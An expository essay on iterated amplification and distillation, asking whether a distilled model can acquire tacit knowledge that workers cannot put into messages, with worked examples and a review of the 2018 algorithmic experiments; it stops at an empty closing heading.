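# Distillation in iterated amplification and knowledge that cannot be put into messages

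## Iterated amplification and the objection from tacit knowledge

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on questions that are too hard for a person to answer or grade. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. Training needs a signal, either correct answers to copy or a score to raise. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but no one can measure how well a transit plan worked until perhaps ten years after the decision. Iterated amplification builds the missing signal from smaller judgments that people can make. A person consults several copies of the current model to produce a better answer than one copy could alone (amplification). The model then trains to give that better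 answer directly (distillation).

Iterated amplification assumes that difficult tasks can be divided into pieces that people can pass to each other in writing. Critics object that much expertise cannot be written down, since experts often cannot say what they are relying on. Distillation complicates this objection, because a model trained on many examples can acquire a skill that none of the examples describes.

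### The worker, the copies and the loop

Factored cognition means solving a hard question by splitting it into subquestions that separate workers answer with limited context. Ought (2018), a non-profit organisation, described an arrangement in which each worker receives one question, a workspace, and a time limit of perhaps 15 minutes. The worker can take notes, reply, or ask subquestions, and a different person answers each subquestion in the same way. Only these messages (the subquestions and their answers) pass between workspaces, so no understanding can build up unseen in one person's head. A message may include a pointer to something large, such as a whole book, so that the worker doesn't have to copy it out.

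Such a group can run any algorithm, because its members could act out the interpreter of a programming language step by step. Ought therefore concluded that if the group fails at a problem, it is because people working in short stints could not come up with the right program.

Christiano and colleagues write H for the worker, X for the model and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. Four processes run in parallel:

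1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion, which a copy of X answers. After a fixed number of such exchanges H writes a final answer A.
2. A second model, H′, trains on the records of these sessions to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the subanswers.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers many more questions, which yields a large stock of (Q, A) pairs.
4. X trains on the pairs.

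At the start, X answers at random and H gets no help from it. H can still answer some easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones, and X learns the resulting answers, so it can handle a growing range of questions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a network, where a person splits the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. Further splitting leads to tasks as small as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The only tests at that date used five toy algorithmic tasks, with a program in H's role.

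Distillation keeps down the number of workers needed. If every worker consults two others, a tree with n levels needs on the order of 2ⁿ workers. A distilled model replaces a whole subtree, so each new round needs only the worker and a few calls to X. But the copy is imperfect. Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) explains that amplification raises ability by some amount a and distillation lowers it by some amount d, so a round is worth running only if a is larger than d.

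The ideal behind the loop is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), Paul Christiano imagines a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the same machine, so Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, without end. Every copy has all of Hugh's abilities, but the copies share only messages. HCH involves no training and no weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts).

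X differs from HCH on this point. It is trained on pairs of questions and final answers, without the subquestions in between. Christiano and colleagues expect that X will generally not reproduce the worker's procedure, and that it may learn heuristics that treat a problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage because solving the parts separately can be much less efficient.

### What people know and cannot tell

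The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with a cyclist who can keep her balance but cannot explain how, or explains it wrongly. On his analysis, she attends to the ride as a whole and knows the many small muscular acts she relies on only through what they contribute to it. If she turned her full attention to those acts, she could not keep riding. Recognising a face has the same structure. The British police of Polanyi's day kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, and even then the picture served as only one clue among others. *The Tacit Dimension* later stated the idea in the words most writers now quote: "we can know more than we can tell".

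Polanyi anticipated the reply that people do teach such skills. He answered that teaching ultimately depends on pointing at examples, from which the pupil has to work out the skill by his own effort. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces a passage in which an apprentice, by watching and copying, picks up rules of the art that the master does not explicitly know.

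He also granted that an observer with a camera can identify some of the movements in a skill, but never everything that coordinates them. Tacit knowledge in this sense is therefore knowledge that its owner cannot fully state, though someone else may later state part of it.

The objection to factored cognition is that workers share only messages, so a worker who cannot describe a skill cannot hand it to another worker. She can still use it in her own workspace, and HCH gives every copy of Hugh whatever Hugh can do in a short sitting. But the arrangement has no place for skill that takes longer to form, or that depends on seeing more information than one workspace holds. The hard cases Ought lists call for this kind of skill. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook has built up intuitions by solving dozens of easier problems, whereas a worker who opens the book at that page has 15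 minutes and whatever notes others have left. A person who checks a politician's claim updates an opaque mental picture of the evidence, using heuristics that are hard to put into words. Ought proposed such problems as tests and did not claim to know what the results would be.

### What one training pair changes

Distillation resembles Polanyi's apprenticeship more than it resembles a written instruction. Let θ stand for the weights of X, and p(A | Q; θ) for the probability that X with those weights gives answer A to question Q. X writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of the whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

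log p(A | Q; θ) = Σₜ log p(aₜ | Q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ)

Training on the pair moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises this sum fastest:

θ′ = θ + η ∇ log p(A | Q; θ)

Here ∇ log p gives the rate at which the log-probability changes with each weight, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. (The 2018 models used Adam, a refinement of this rule.) A small step raises the log-probability of A by about η ‖∇ log p(A | Q; θ)‖².

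The same step also alters the answers to other questions, because all questions share one set of weights. For another pair (Q\*, A\*), the log-probability changes by about

η ∇ log p(A\* | Q\*; θ) · ∇ log p(A | Q; θ)

This dot product is positive when similar changes to the weights make both answers more likely. Over thousands of pairs, the changes that many answers share add up, while those specific to single examples tend to cancel. The resulting skill is in the accumulated sum, so training can produce it without anyone stating it, even though nobody could infer it from any one pair.

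"Distillation" has another meaning in machine learning, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made standard in 2015. In their method, a small network learns to match the full output probabilities of a large one, called the teacher. If the teacher gives a picture 90% for "dog", 9% for "wolf" and 1% for "car", the small network learns from that single picture that dogs look more like wolves than like cars. Training raises Σ q(A | Q) log p(A | Q; θ), where q is the teacher's probabilities and the sum is over all possible answers. Distillation in iterated amplification usually supplies only one answer per question, and a human worker can't supply the full probabilities. If the worker's answers behave like random draws from q, the average training step is the same, but X needs many examples to learn what Hinton's small network can learn from one.

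### A reviewer and 10,000 verdicts

An experienced programmer who reviews other people's code can open a program and sense within a minute that it will be hard to maintain, and she is usually right.

A colleague asks her what rule she uses to flag programs. She mentions long functions, deep nesting and too many dependencies. The colleague applies the rule and flags a long but harmless table of constants, which she would have passed. He then passes a short program in which two modules each rely on the other to check the input, which she would have flagged. She adds two exceptions to the rule, then needs more for the next batch of programs. Her messages are accurate but incomplete, and they don't give her colleague her skill.

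Now let her skip the explanation and give verdicts on 10,000 programs, and let X train on the verdicts. A toy version of X shows what happens. Suppose it has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and registers two features of each program: f₁, the number of modules that change the same shared variable, and f₂, the number of functions with misleading names. It computes the score w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ and converts the score into a probability p of "hard to maintain" with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The general update then reduces to

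Δw = η (y − p) f

where y is 1 if she says "hard to maintain" and 0 if she does not. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5, and η is 0.1. She condemns a program with features (2, 1). The weights become 0.10 and 0.05, and p for that program rises to 0.56. For a program with features (1, 0), which she has never seen, p rises to about 0.525. After thousands of such steps the two weights express a balance between shared variables and bad names that she never put into words. A real network has vastly more weights and also learns which features to compute, so its version of the skill may match nothing that she or anyone else has a name for.

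Another worker can now ask X about a new program and get back a verdict as a message, while the skill X used to reach it stays in X's weights.

This improves on the written rule, but it has limits. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 of them carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of plain text. She could have typed that much in a few minutes if she had known what to type. Her verdicts alone therefore cannot build a detailed understanding of software, but they can select and tune one that X largely has already or can form from the programs themselves. Training may also select the wrong thing. If the careless programmers in her company happen to write few comments, X can match most of her verdicts by counting comments, and it will then misjudge a tidy program that has none.

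A model might also put the knowledge behind the reviewer's verdicts into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes that language models infer an expert's hidden decision process from examples of her decisions and write it out as steps for novices to follow. Where that works, the reviewer's knowledge was unstated but could have been put into a message. The objection would then apply only to whatever the description leaves out.

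### Where the knowledge comes from

The reviewer's verdicts came from her own judgment, and Christiano and colleagues rely on that kind of judgment throughout. Their scheme has no outside measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the worker combines the subanswers, which usually requires value judgments as well as facts, and X is supposed to learn that standard along with the competence.

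Slow reasoning can also turn into fast judgment. Suppose a hundred workers trace the dependencies of a program, estimate how much work likely changes would take, and combine the results into a verdict. X trains on such verdicts and learns to produce them without the intermediate steps. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the method, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes distillation as learning to guess the result of a slow process directly. X may then be as unable as the reviewer to explain its verdicts, but everything that went into the verdicts it trained on once passed through a message or some worker's judgment.

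Outside data consists of observations or rewards from the world that do not pass through a worker's judgment. For code, it could be five years of repair records showing which programs took the most hours to fix. A model trained on these records can find patterns that neither the reviewer nor the hundred workers noticed. The 2018 method uses no external reward, but Ought pointed out that workers could specify a procedure and apply it to very large external data sets to generate training pairs.

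X may also bring knowledge from pretraining, its initial training on a large general corpus. Ought mentioned this possibility in 2018, and the 10,000-bit calculation shows how much could depend on it. Researchers disagree about how far this knowledge extends, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports both positions. Budding argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, though Davies himself denied that neural networks have it. Collins and Thorne replied in 2026 that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by drawing on knowledge that forms in conversation within small expert groups, which language models cannot currently access. If they are right, a larger corpus of published text will not supply that judgment, but verdicts from a member of the group might.

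The reviewer's case is easy for distillation because she can take in a whole program and already has the skill. A system of several million lines is too large for anyone's workspace. Workers would have to examine it in parts and assemble a verdict from messages, and X would train on whatever verdict they reached. Does distillation answer the objection from tacit knowledge in such a case, or only move it to the amplification step, where the verdicts come from?

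## Ramanujan's guesses and the argument that distillation only moves the problem

In Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrated the objection with the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who would hear a very difficult problem and answer it immediately. When people asked how, Ramanujan said he had asked himself what the answer should be, seen that it should be a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. Shah said this does not sound very decomposable and seems to need "magic flashes of intuition". He expected such cases to be the hard ones for factored cognition.

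A continued fraction is a number in the form of nested fractions, such as √2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). The problem in the usual version of the story concerns a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The house numbers to the left of one particular house add up to the same total as those to its right. If that house has number x and the street has n houses, then x² = n(n + 1)/2, which rearranges to

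(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1

The fraction (2n + 1)/(2x) must therefore be very close to √2. Cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at successive depths gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The fraction 577/408 gives a street of 288 houses and house number 204, the only solution in the range. Ramanujan's continued fraction gave all the solutions, for streets of any length.

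Workers could solve the puzzle without Ramanujan's insight. There are 451 possible street lengths, so each worker can take one value of n and check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. Shah thought factored cognition might cope with Ramanujan's problems partly by trying exponentially many possibilities. He added that workers might discover intuitions that work in practice and rely on them for that reason alone. A worker who noticed that 3/2, 17/12 and 99/70 all fit the equation could send the others a message telling them to try the continued fraction for √2.

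Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, objected on the same podcast that nobody can answer a mathematical problem by searching exponentially far. For example, if 61 replaces the 2 in the puzzle's equation, so that a² − 61b² = 1, the smallest solution in positive whole numbers has b = 226,153,980. Workers who try each b in turn need more than 226 million checks, while the continued fraction for √61 reaches the solution in about twenty steps. Shlegeris thought distillation could help when the workers' process is huge only because it is inefficient, since training might then find a shorter way to the same answers. Shah replied that a shorter way must exist for any problem that someone can solve instantly, but he called it an open question whether distillation would find it. Shlegeris put the chance that factored cognition basically works at 30 to 50%, and Shah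 said that after a day's thought he might settle on any figure between 20 and 80%.

### Mental steps that nobody can split

Rafael Harth, who has written about factored cognition, argues that Ramanujan's flashes of insight differ from ordinary thought only in their reach. Most people who read "5 × 8" think "40" without being able to observe how they got it. Someone who catches a ball cannot observe the calculation that put her hand in the right place. Harth says people call a result intuition when they cannot explain it afterwards. A mathematician who feels that a conjecture is true and finds a short proof two minutes later stops calling her first judgment intuition, although the proof played no part in it.

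D'Alessandro and Stevens, in a paper on how mathematicians work, define mature intuition as a capacity for fast, fluent, reliable and insightful inference about some subject. This covers experts whether or not they can explain their reasoning. For factored cognition, being able to explain matters more than being fluent, because another worker can use a proof but not someone else's fluency.

Harth describes a person's abilities as a library of cognitive primitives, mental steps that produce a result without the person being able to inspect how. A programmer's library probably includes 2¹⁰ = 1024. Someone else might have to keep doubling 2 until she reaches 512, then work out 500 + 500 = 1000, 12 + 12 = 24 and 1000 + 24 = 1024. Each of these sums is a primitive for her. A task can't be split beyond such steps because the person doing it can't see inside them. Even in HCH, where she can consult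 copies of herself about anything, she decides what to make of their answers inside her own head.

Experts have much more powerful primitives. A chess professional looks at a position and senses how promising it is, and Ramanujan went from the statement of a problem to the form of its answer. Harth thinks such primitives usually come from talent and long exposure to examples. He mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours for mastering a field, though he doubts that it is literally true. That would be 40,000 sessions of 15 minutes, but 40,000 workers who each spend 15 minutes are not equivalent to one person who has practised for 10,000 hours, because each worker passes on only what she writes down.

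However, the designers can choose their worker. Shlegeris suggested hiring people, giving them a month of training and keeping only the better half. The designers could go further and hire an established expert, whose primitives would be available at every point in the tree. Harth accepts this but argues that the tree still could not significantly expand the expert's set of primitives. Short sessions produce some new primitives, since all learning probably does, but they exclude the large class that forms only when one person works on a subject for a long time.

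### The relocation claim

Distillation seems to offer a way round Harth's argument, since X can see far more examples than any worker sees in 15 minutes. The relocation claim is that this changes nothing essential, because all those examples come from the workers. Write X(n) for the model after n rounds. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* sets out the loop in essentially this form:

X(n+1) = Distill(Amplify^H(X(n)))

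*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name imitative amplification for the version in which the model trains to imitate the amplified system. Suppose the imitation is perfect, so that Distill(S) gives the same answer as the system S to every question. Distill then drops out of the equation:

X(n+1) = Amplify^H(X(n))

After one round, X(1) answers like a worker who could consult copies of X(0), the untrained model. After two rounds, X(2) answers like a worker who could consult workers who could consult X(0). By induction, X(n) answers like a tree with n levels of workers above copies of X(0), where only messages pass between levels. Shah described the same growth in Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, where each round adds one level to the tree that the model approximates.

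HCH is the arrangement that further amplification leaves unchanged:

HCH = Amplify^H(HCH)

Suppose that, for some question, the workers on every branch stop asking subquestions within d levels. Once n is at least d, none of them consults X(0), and X(n) gives the same answer as HCH. If every question has such a d, HCH is the limit of the process.

If a question requires a skill that none of the workers has and that messages cannot build up, no tree of message-passing workers can answer it, and neither can X(n) for any n. Shah drew the same conclusion about workers with ten minutes each. If they can't solve the last problem in a textbook that is new to them, a method that starts from such workers can't solve it either.

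The derivation places no limit on how X stores what it learns. X's weights may hold a procedure that no worker used and that nobody could describe. The claim is only that this procedure gives answers the tree would have given.

### What the claim assumes

The claim rests on five premises, and a different part of it fails with each.

1. X imitates the amplified system perfectly. This has to hold for every subquestion that workers ask as well as for the questions that interest the designers, and Christiano and colleagues accordingly require a broad range of training questions. If it fails, X(n) no longer matches the tree and may be worse or better. Small losses can compound. Suppose X copies each answer correctly with probability 0.99, and each new level of difficulty requires five correct subanswers. On the hardest questions of each round, accuracy is 99% after one round, 94% after two, 73%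 after three and 21% after four.

2. Every question bottoms out. A worker who always passes her question on unchanged shows what can go wrong. X(n) then gives whatever answer X(0) gave, however many rounds follow. Without this premise HCH need not be the limit, but X(n) still matches a tree of depth n, so the difficulty still moves to the amplification step.

3. X brings nothing of its own. Pretraining breaks this premise, because X(0) then has knowledge that no worker had and can supply it at the bottom of the tree. X can also draw on such knowledge when it generalises to questions outside its training pairs. The conclusion that X's skill all comes from the workers then fails.

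4. No outside data enters. If X also trains on rewards or measurements from the world, the amplified system no longer determines what counts as a good answer. X can then exceed the tree even with perfect imitation of the workers.

5. Cost carries no weight. A tree in which every worker asks three subquestions, and which continues for twenty levels below the first worker, needs about 5.2 billion workers. At 15 minutes each, that is roughly 149,000 years of continuous work. If X gives the same answers in a second, people can have answers that they could never have obtained from the tree. The objection may still have moved to the amplification step, but it would be wrong to say that distillation had "only" moved it.

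Critics of the method can accept most of this. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* does not seriously object to the distillation step and treats whether it succeeds as mainly an empirical question. It adds that the method also assumes at least some human experts can keep applying amplification until they reach arbitrarily high ability. The argument that distillation only moves the problem also places the difficulty in this assumption.

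### A thousand programs

Suppose each of 1,000 programs will eventually prove either hard or easy to maintain. A novice judges by length alone and is right about 700 of them. The experienced reviewer from the earlier example is right about 900, including all 700 that the novice gets right. Whether the other 100 are hard to maintain depends on undiscovered faults in a software library.

If X trains on the novice's verdicts and imitates them perfectly, it judges 700 programs correctly. A million more labels would not help, because they would only confirm the rule about length. If X trains on the reviewer's verdicts instead, it judges 900 correctly. The extra 200 correct answers reflect a skill she never stated, so distillation has passed on tacit knowledge that her written rule did not. But she is wrong about the last 100 programs, so X is too, and no number of her labels will teach it the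 skill she lacks.

Amplification doesn't automatically fix this. If eleven novices vote on each program and all of them judge by length, they are still right about 700 programs. They would do better if someone asked how many modules change the same variable, but someone would have to know that the question mattered. The reviewer could not tell her colleague everything she relies on, so some useful subquestions may not occur to anyone.

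The result changes if the novice's mistakes are random. Suppose he can recognise a program that will be hard to maintain but is careless, so each verdict has an independent 30% chance of being wrong. A majority vote among eleven such novices is right about 92% of the time, or on roughly 920 programs. X could gain similarly from many careless labels, because random errors tend to cancel across its training updates. It would then learn the rule behind the labels and outperform the person who supplied them. A perfect imitator would copy the novice's carelessness too, so this gain depends on the first premise being false. The vote could also achieve the same gain through messages.

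A student with knowledge of its own might recover some of what a teacher with systematic errors lacks. Suppose pretraining has already given X a good sense of maintainable code. The novice's 700 correct verdicts may be enough for X to identify which of the many things it knows about programs he is asking for. X might then apply its own judgment to the other 300. If training continues until X matches every label, however, X will learn his rule about length and lose the advantage. Training a stronger student on a weaker supervisor's labels is called weak-to-strong training. *EnsemW2S* (2024) trained weak experts on human-level data, combined their outputs token by token to make a stronger supervisor, and used it to train a strong student. It reports significant improvements, including on data unlike the training set. The student was already strong, so the result concerns the third premise and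 does not show that distillation creates a missing skill from the weak labels alone.

Outside data, such as the repair records mentioned earlier, could reach the last 100 programs. The new knowledge would then come from the records, and distillation would put it into X's weights.

### Having a skill and calling it

Once X has learned from the reviewer, the novice can ask X about each program and pass on its verdicts. His own answers are now right for 900 programs, although he knows no more about maintenance than before. He can call the skill, meaning he can get its results on request, but nobody has transmitted it to him, because it stays in X's weights.

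Calling a skill is often enough. A worker who must decide which of 40 modules to rewrite first can ask X about each one and combine the answers with cost estimates, so the reviewer's tacit knowledge informs a decision she never considered. The objection to factored cognition is therefore too strong if it rules out any role for tacit skill in a system whose members exchange only messages. HCH already allowed such calls when H is an expert. With distillation, they take few resources and remain available after she has gone home.

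The novice still lacks the reviewer's skill when he has to write a program himself. He can produce fifty drafts, send each to X and keep the one it rates highest, but the reviewer's skill would help her avoid most of the bad drafts as she writes. X's verdicts don't show the novice which line to change, and he has little chance of noticing when X has relied on a misleading sign, such as the number of comments. He could use X to generate programs too, but someone would first have to supply examples of that skill, which again raises the question of where the examples come from.

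### Why amplify at all

Issa Rice asked Shah how iterated amplification could reach human ability on every task. Shah first left out distillation and imagined that amplification doubled the time he had to think. Starting from one day, thirteen doublings would give him 2¹³ = 8,192 days, or about 22 years. He hoped this was an upper bound on the time he would need to match any answer Rice could give in a day, since Rice had been alive for about that long. He thought that with enough time the system could reproduce by explicit reasoning whatever a person achieves by intuition, which he identified as the hypothesis behind factored cognition. Distillation was meant only to add speed, though in practice it would reduce ability somewhat.

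Rice asked why X needed the amplified system. If a robot can learn to match Shah by observing a team of 8,192 Shahs, he asked, why can't it learn the same thing by observing one Shah for long enough? Shah replied that it could, but inefficiently. A designer can improve the data by amplifying the system that produces it, or improve X's accuracy by training on more data, and alternating between the two is much more efficient than only training on more data. When Rice suggested that amplification mainly supplied more data, Shah answered that the data also had to be better, as when an amplified system writes better speeches or plays stronger chess.

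Shah's appeal to efficiency answers Rice when a person already has the skill. X can learn the reviewer's judgment from her verdicts without anyone splitting a question, as long as it gets enough of them. Distillation can therefore transfer a skill that the reviewer could not explain, so it does more than speed up explicit reasoning. But the appeal to efficiency does not answer Rice when nobody has the skill. If X already imitates the reviewer perfectly and gets 900 answers right, more of her verdicts will never raise that to 950. That improvement requires better data, which amplification can provide only if the workers can find the other 50 answers by exchanging messages.

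Christiano and colleagues think X may learn holistic heuristics, which complicates Shah's view of distillation as a matter of speed. If these heuristics always give the same answers as the workers, the only gain is speed, and the claim that distillation only moves the problem stands. But two procedures can agree on every training question and differ on a new one. Suppose workers assess a large program module by module, while X learns to assess the pattern of connections across the whole program. On a new program, X might detect a harmful interaction between two modules that different workers had examined separately. It might also misjudge an unfamiliar design that the workers could have assessed correctly by tracing each dependency. The derivation can't show which will happen, because it assumes that X and the tree agree on every question.

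## The 2018 experiments on five algorithmic tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on problems whose answers a computer can check. They could therefore measure how closely X followed the amplified system, and compare X with a model trained on the correct answers. A short program served as H, because a human training signal would have complicated a first test. OpenAI intended to bring in people later.

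In every task, X receives a context, which is a set of facts such as the edges of a graph, and answers questions about it. H never sees the whole context. H can ask primitive questions, which look up a single fact and always return the right answer. It sends all other subquestions to X. The size of the context, N, grows from 8 to 64 during training. The last column of the table gives the total number of queries to H in a training run.

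| Task | Context and question | How H splits the question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A reshuffling σ of N numbers. Where does x end up after k rounds of σ, for k from 2 to 63? | Ask where x is after half the rounds, then ask the same from there. Look up one more step if k is odd. | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | A table for a function f, and N definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z). What is the value of x? | Look up the definition of x, ask for y and z, and look up f(y, z). | 6,000 |
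| Wildcard search | A function f on six-digit binary strings, with N non-zero values. What is the sum of f over all strings that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 in place of the first asterisk, then 1, and add the two sums. | 10,000 |
| Union find | Several separate trees with N vertices in all and one labelled vertex in each tree. What is the label in the tree that contains x? | Ask for a vertex on the way from x to the labelled one, then ask for the label in that vertex's tree. | 20,000 |
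| Shortest path | A graph of N vertices and 2N one-way edges. How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first vertex on the path, then for the distance from there. | 24,000 |

Each task has a direct solution, which the researchers pretended not to know. Applying H's rule repeatedly, down to single lookups, also works but is very inefficient. A pattern of six asterisks needs 64 lookups. In sequential assignments, two definitions may both use y, and workers who can't see each other's results will work out y twice, a duplication that multiplies over dozens of definitions.

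### How the training ran

H′, the model that learns to stand in for H, had to keep training until the end because X kept improving, so H′ kept receiving subanswers unlike those in its earlier records. To keep training stable, the amplified system used an average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches instead of the latest weights.

Training began with N = 8, and the difficulty increased each time X matched at least 85% of the answers in its current data. Those answers came from the amplified system, so even the decision to increase the difficulty required no correct answers from outside. H returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, and the accuracy calculation excluded these cases. Because most subanswers were nonsense early in training, X might otherwise have reached 85% by always predicting a question mark.

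X learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than the model trained on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, hundreds or thousands of times the number of queries to H. X needed less outside supervision, but it did not learn from fewer question-answer pairs. A run lasted at least 100,000 batches of 50 contexts each, with an average of 40 questions per context, which comes to at least 200 million questions. X trained on each pair about ten times, so there were about 20 million different pairs or more. H′ and X generated these pairs themselves, which roughly doubled the computation per question.

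X's accuracy always stayed a little below that of the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because it needs several correct subanswers to produce one correct answer. These losses did not accumulate enough to make training fail. H can square or cube a permutation with lookups alone, so accuracy on those questions soon approached 100%. Training included easy questions throughout, and as X became reliable on them, the targets for harder questions improved.

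### The 63rd power of a permutation

A permutation σ sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, and no two numbers go to the same place. Write σᵏ(x) for the result of starting at x and applying σ k times. H uses two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

For example, a permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 8 might have two cycles, 1 → 3 → 5 → 2 → 7 → 1 and 4 → 8 → 6 → 4. To find σ⁶³(1), H asks X for σ³¹(1) and gets 3, then asks for σ³¹(3) and gets 5. H then looks up σ(5) and answers 2. With a trained X, this takes two calls and one lookup.

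Without a trained X, a worker must answer each call by splitting it again. The worker with exponent 63 needs two workers with exponent 31, then four with exponent 15, eight with 7 and sixteen with 3. The last sixteen make three lookups each and the other fifteen make one each, so the 31 workers make 63 lookups in total. One person with the table in front of her would need the same number to follow the arrows from 1.

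She might also notice that 1 lies on a loop of five numbers. Since 63 = 12 × 5 + 3, taking 63 steps from 1 means going round the loop twelve times and then three steps further, to 2. H's rules contain no such shortcut, but X could find one because it receives the whole table.

### What X gained

X had σ in its context throughout, and training kept drawing new permutations, so memorising any of them would not have helped. X had to learn to compute powers of whatever permutation it received. It used six layers to encode the context and three more to answer a question, so it needed a faster method than following 63 arrows at one arrow per layer.

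A later theoretical result suggests how a network can manage this. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a related task in which a transformer, like X, must apply a chain of k permutations. After one layer, the network has stored where each number goes in one step. In the next layer, each number's position copies what is stored at the position it points to, which gives the result of two steps. Further layers give four steps, then eight, and so on, for all starting points at once. If k is a power of two, log₂ k + 1 layers are enough, which is seven layers for k = 64. The construction shows that a small number of layers need not be an obstacle, but it doesn't show what X learned, because it needs about 37,000 numbers per position for 64 permutations of 64 elements, and X had only 512.

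Wang and colleagues also distinguish facts in the input from facts in the weights. If a model reads that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, it can work out when John plays only if its weights already connect quarterbacks with football. Their task includes hidden permutations that, like this connection, never appear in the input. The 2018 tasks had none. Each instance included all its facts, so X's weights contributed only a procedure.

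That procedure could also have been sent as a message. H's two rules fit in two lines, and anyone who understands repeated doubling can describe the procedure in a paragraph. The version in X's weights may be unreadable, but X's skill at this task is not tacit in the way the code reviewer's is, because people can write down another procedure that does the same job. X gained speed on permutation powering because one call replaced a tree of workers. Its answers were never more accurate than the amplified system's, as the relocation claim predicts.

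Amplification may also have helped X's training by mixing easier questions with harder ones. Wang and colleagues proved that a broad class of learning methods, often used as a model of gradient descent, needs data or computing time exponential in k if it trains only on the hardest chains. If easier chains are included, gradient descent can learn from polynomially many examples, whether the easier chains come first or all lengths are mixed together. In permutation powering, questions with exponents 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 were equally common. Christiano and colleagues chose this distribution so that X would practise every subquestion H might ask, but it also provided the kind of mixture that makes long chains learnable. However, the theorem assumes correct answers at every level, whereas amplification has to produce its own. The model trained on correct answers also needed a gradual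 increase in problem size, so that part of the curriculum was not a benefit of amplification.

### X sees more than H

X takes in all the facts of a context at once, while H and H′ work only with questions and answers. X therefore encodes a context once and then answers many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster. This division also extends the method to material too large for a worker to take in. Christiano and colleagues give the example of asking what the biggest risks would be in carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. A worker can split that question into smaller ones without reading the document, and look at small parts of it when she needs to.

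In such a case X can detect a pattern that no single worker could see. That partly answers the worry that a skill may depend on more information than fits into one workspace. But X still trains on answers that workers assemble from small parts. If a risk arises only from page 2 and page 80 together, and no worker asks about that combination, the target answer will leave the risk out. Training will then push X to leave it out too, even though X may have all the information needed to see it. X's wider view helps it reach the workers' answer faster, or reach it where they would have made a random slip, but doesn't by itself change what they count as correct.

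### A question among its own subquestions

Shortest path, the task with the most queries to H, uses a less obvious decomposition. To find the distance from x to y, H first checks whether an edge leads straight from x to y. If not, it asks X for the first vertex on the path, checks that x has an edge to that vertex, asks for the distance from there to y and adds 1. This leaves the question of how to find the first vertex. H proceeds as follows:

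1. Ask X for the first vertex on the path from x to y, which is the very question H has to answer. Call the reply z.
2. Get another candidate, w. Half the time H puts the same question to X again, and half the time it looks up a random neighbour of x.
3. Check that both candidates are neighbours of x. If only one is, answer with that one. If neither is, answer with a random neighbour.
4. If both are neighbours, ask X how far each is from y and answer with the closer one. (The paper prints z instead of y at this point, evidently a slip, since z is itself one of the candidates.)

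At the start X's replies are useless, so H mostly answers with random neighbours, and X learns to do the same. From then on H can choose between two candidates, and the choice tends to improve the guess. Let x have two neighbours, of which b is closer to y, and let p be the probability that X names b. The other candidate is also b with probability ½p + ¼. If the distances are right, H misses b only when both candidates are wrong, so the probability that H answers b is

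p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(¾ − ½p)

If p starts at 50% and X copies H's answers in the same proportions, p rises to 75% after one round, 91% after two and 97% after three. Better first steps also produce better distances, because H computes a distance by following X's proposed path.

Every worker passes this question on unchanged, so in principle the recursion never ends, and such a tree can get stuck at X(0). Here, however, H adds a new candidate and a comparison, so each further level can do better than the one below it. A tree of people could carry out the same search to any chosen depth, but would have to start again from random guesses for each new question. With distillation, X's weights preserve the improvement from one round to the next. Because the graphs keep changing, the weights store a better way of guessing the first step in any graph of this kind, rather than the best path through one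 particular graph.

This is as close as the 2018 experiments come to developing an intuition. H has no rule for telling from a graph which way to go, but by the end X can propose a good first step immediately. That skill came entirely from lookups, random trials and comparisons that H could specify. So workers can sometimes build a skill that none of them has, provided they can tell which of two attempts is better. The method would not help the novice from the earlier example choose between two drafts of a program if he judges them only by length.

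### What the experiments leave open

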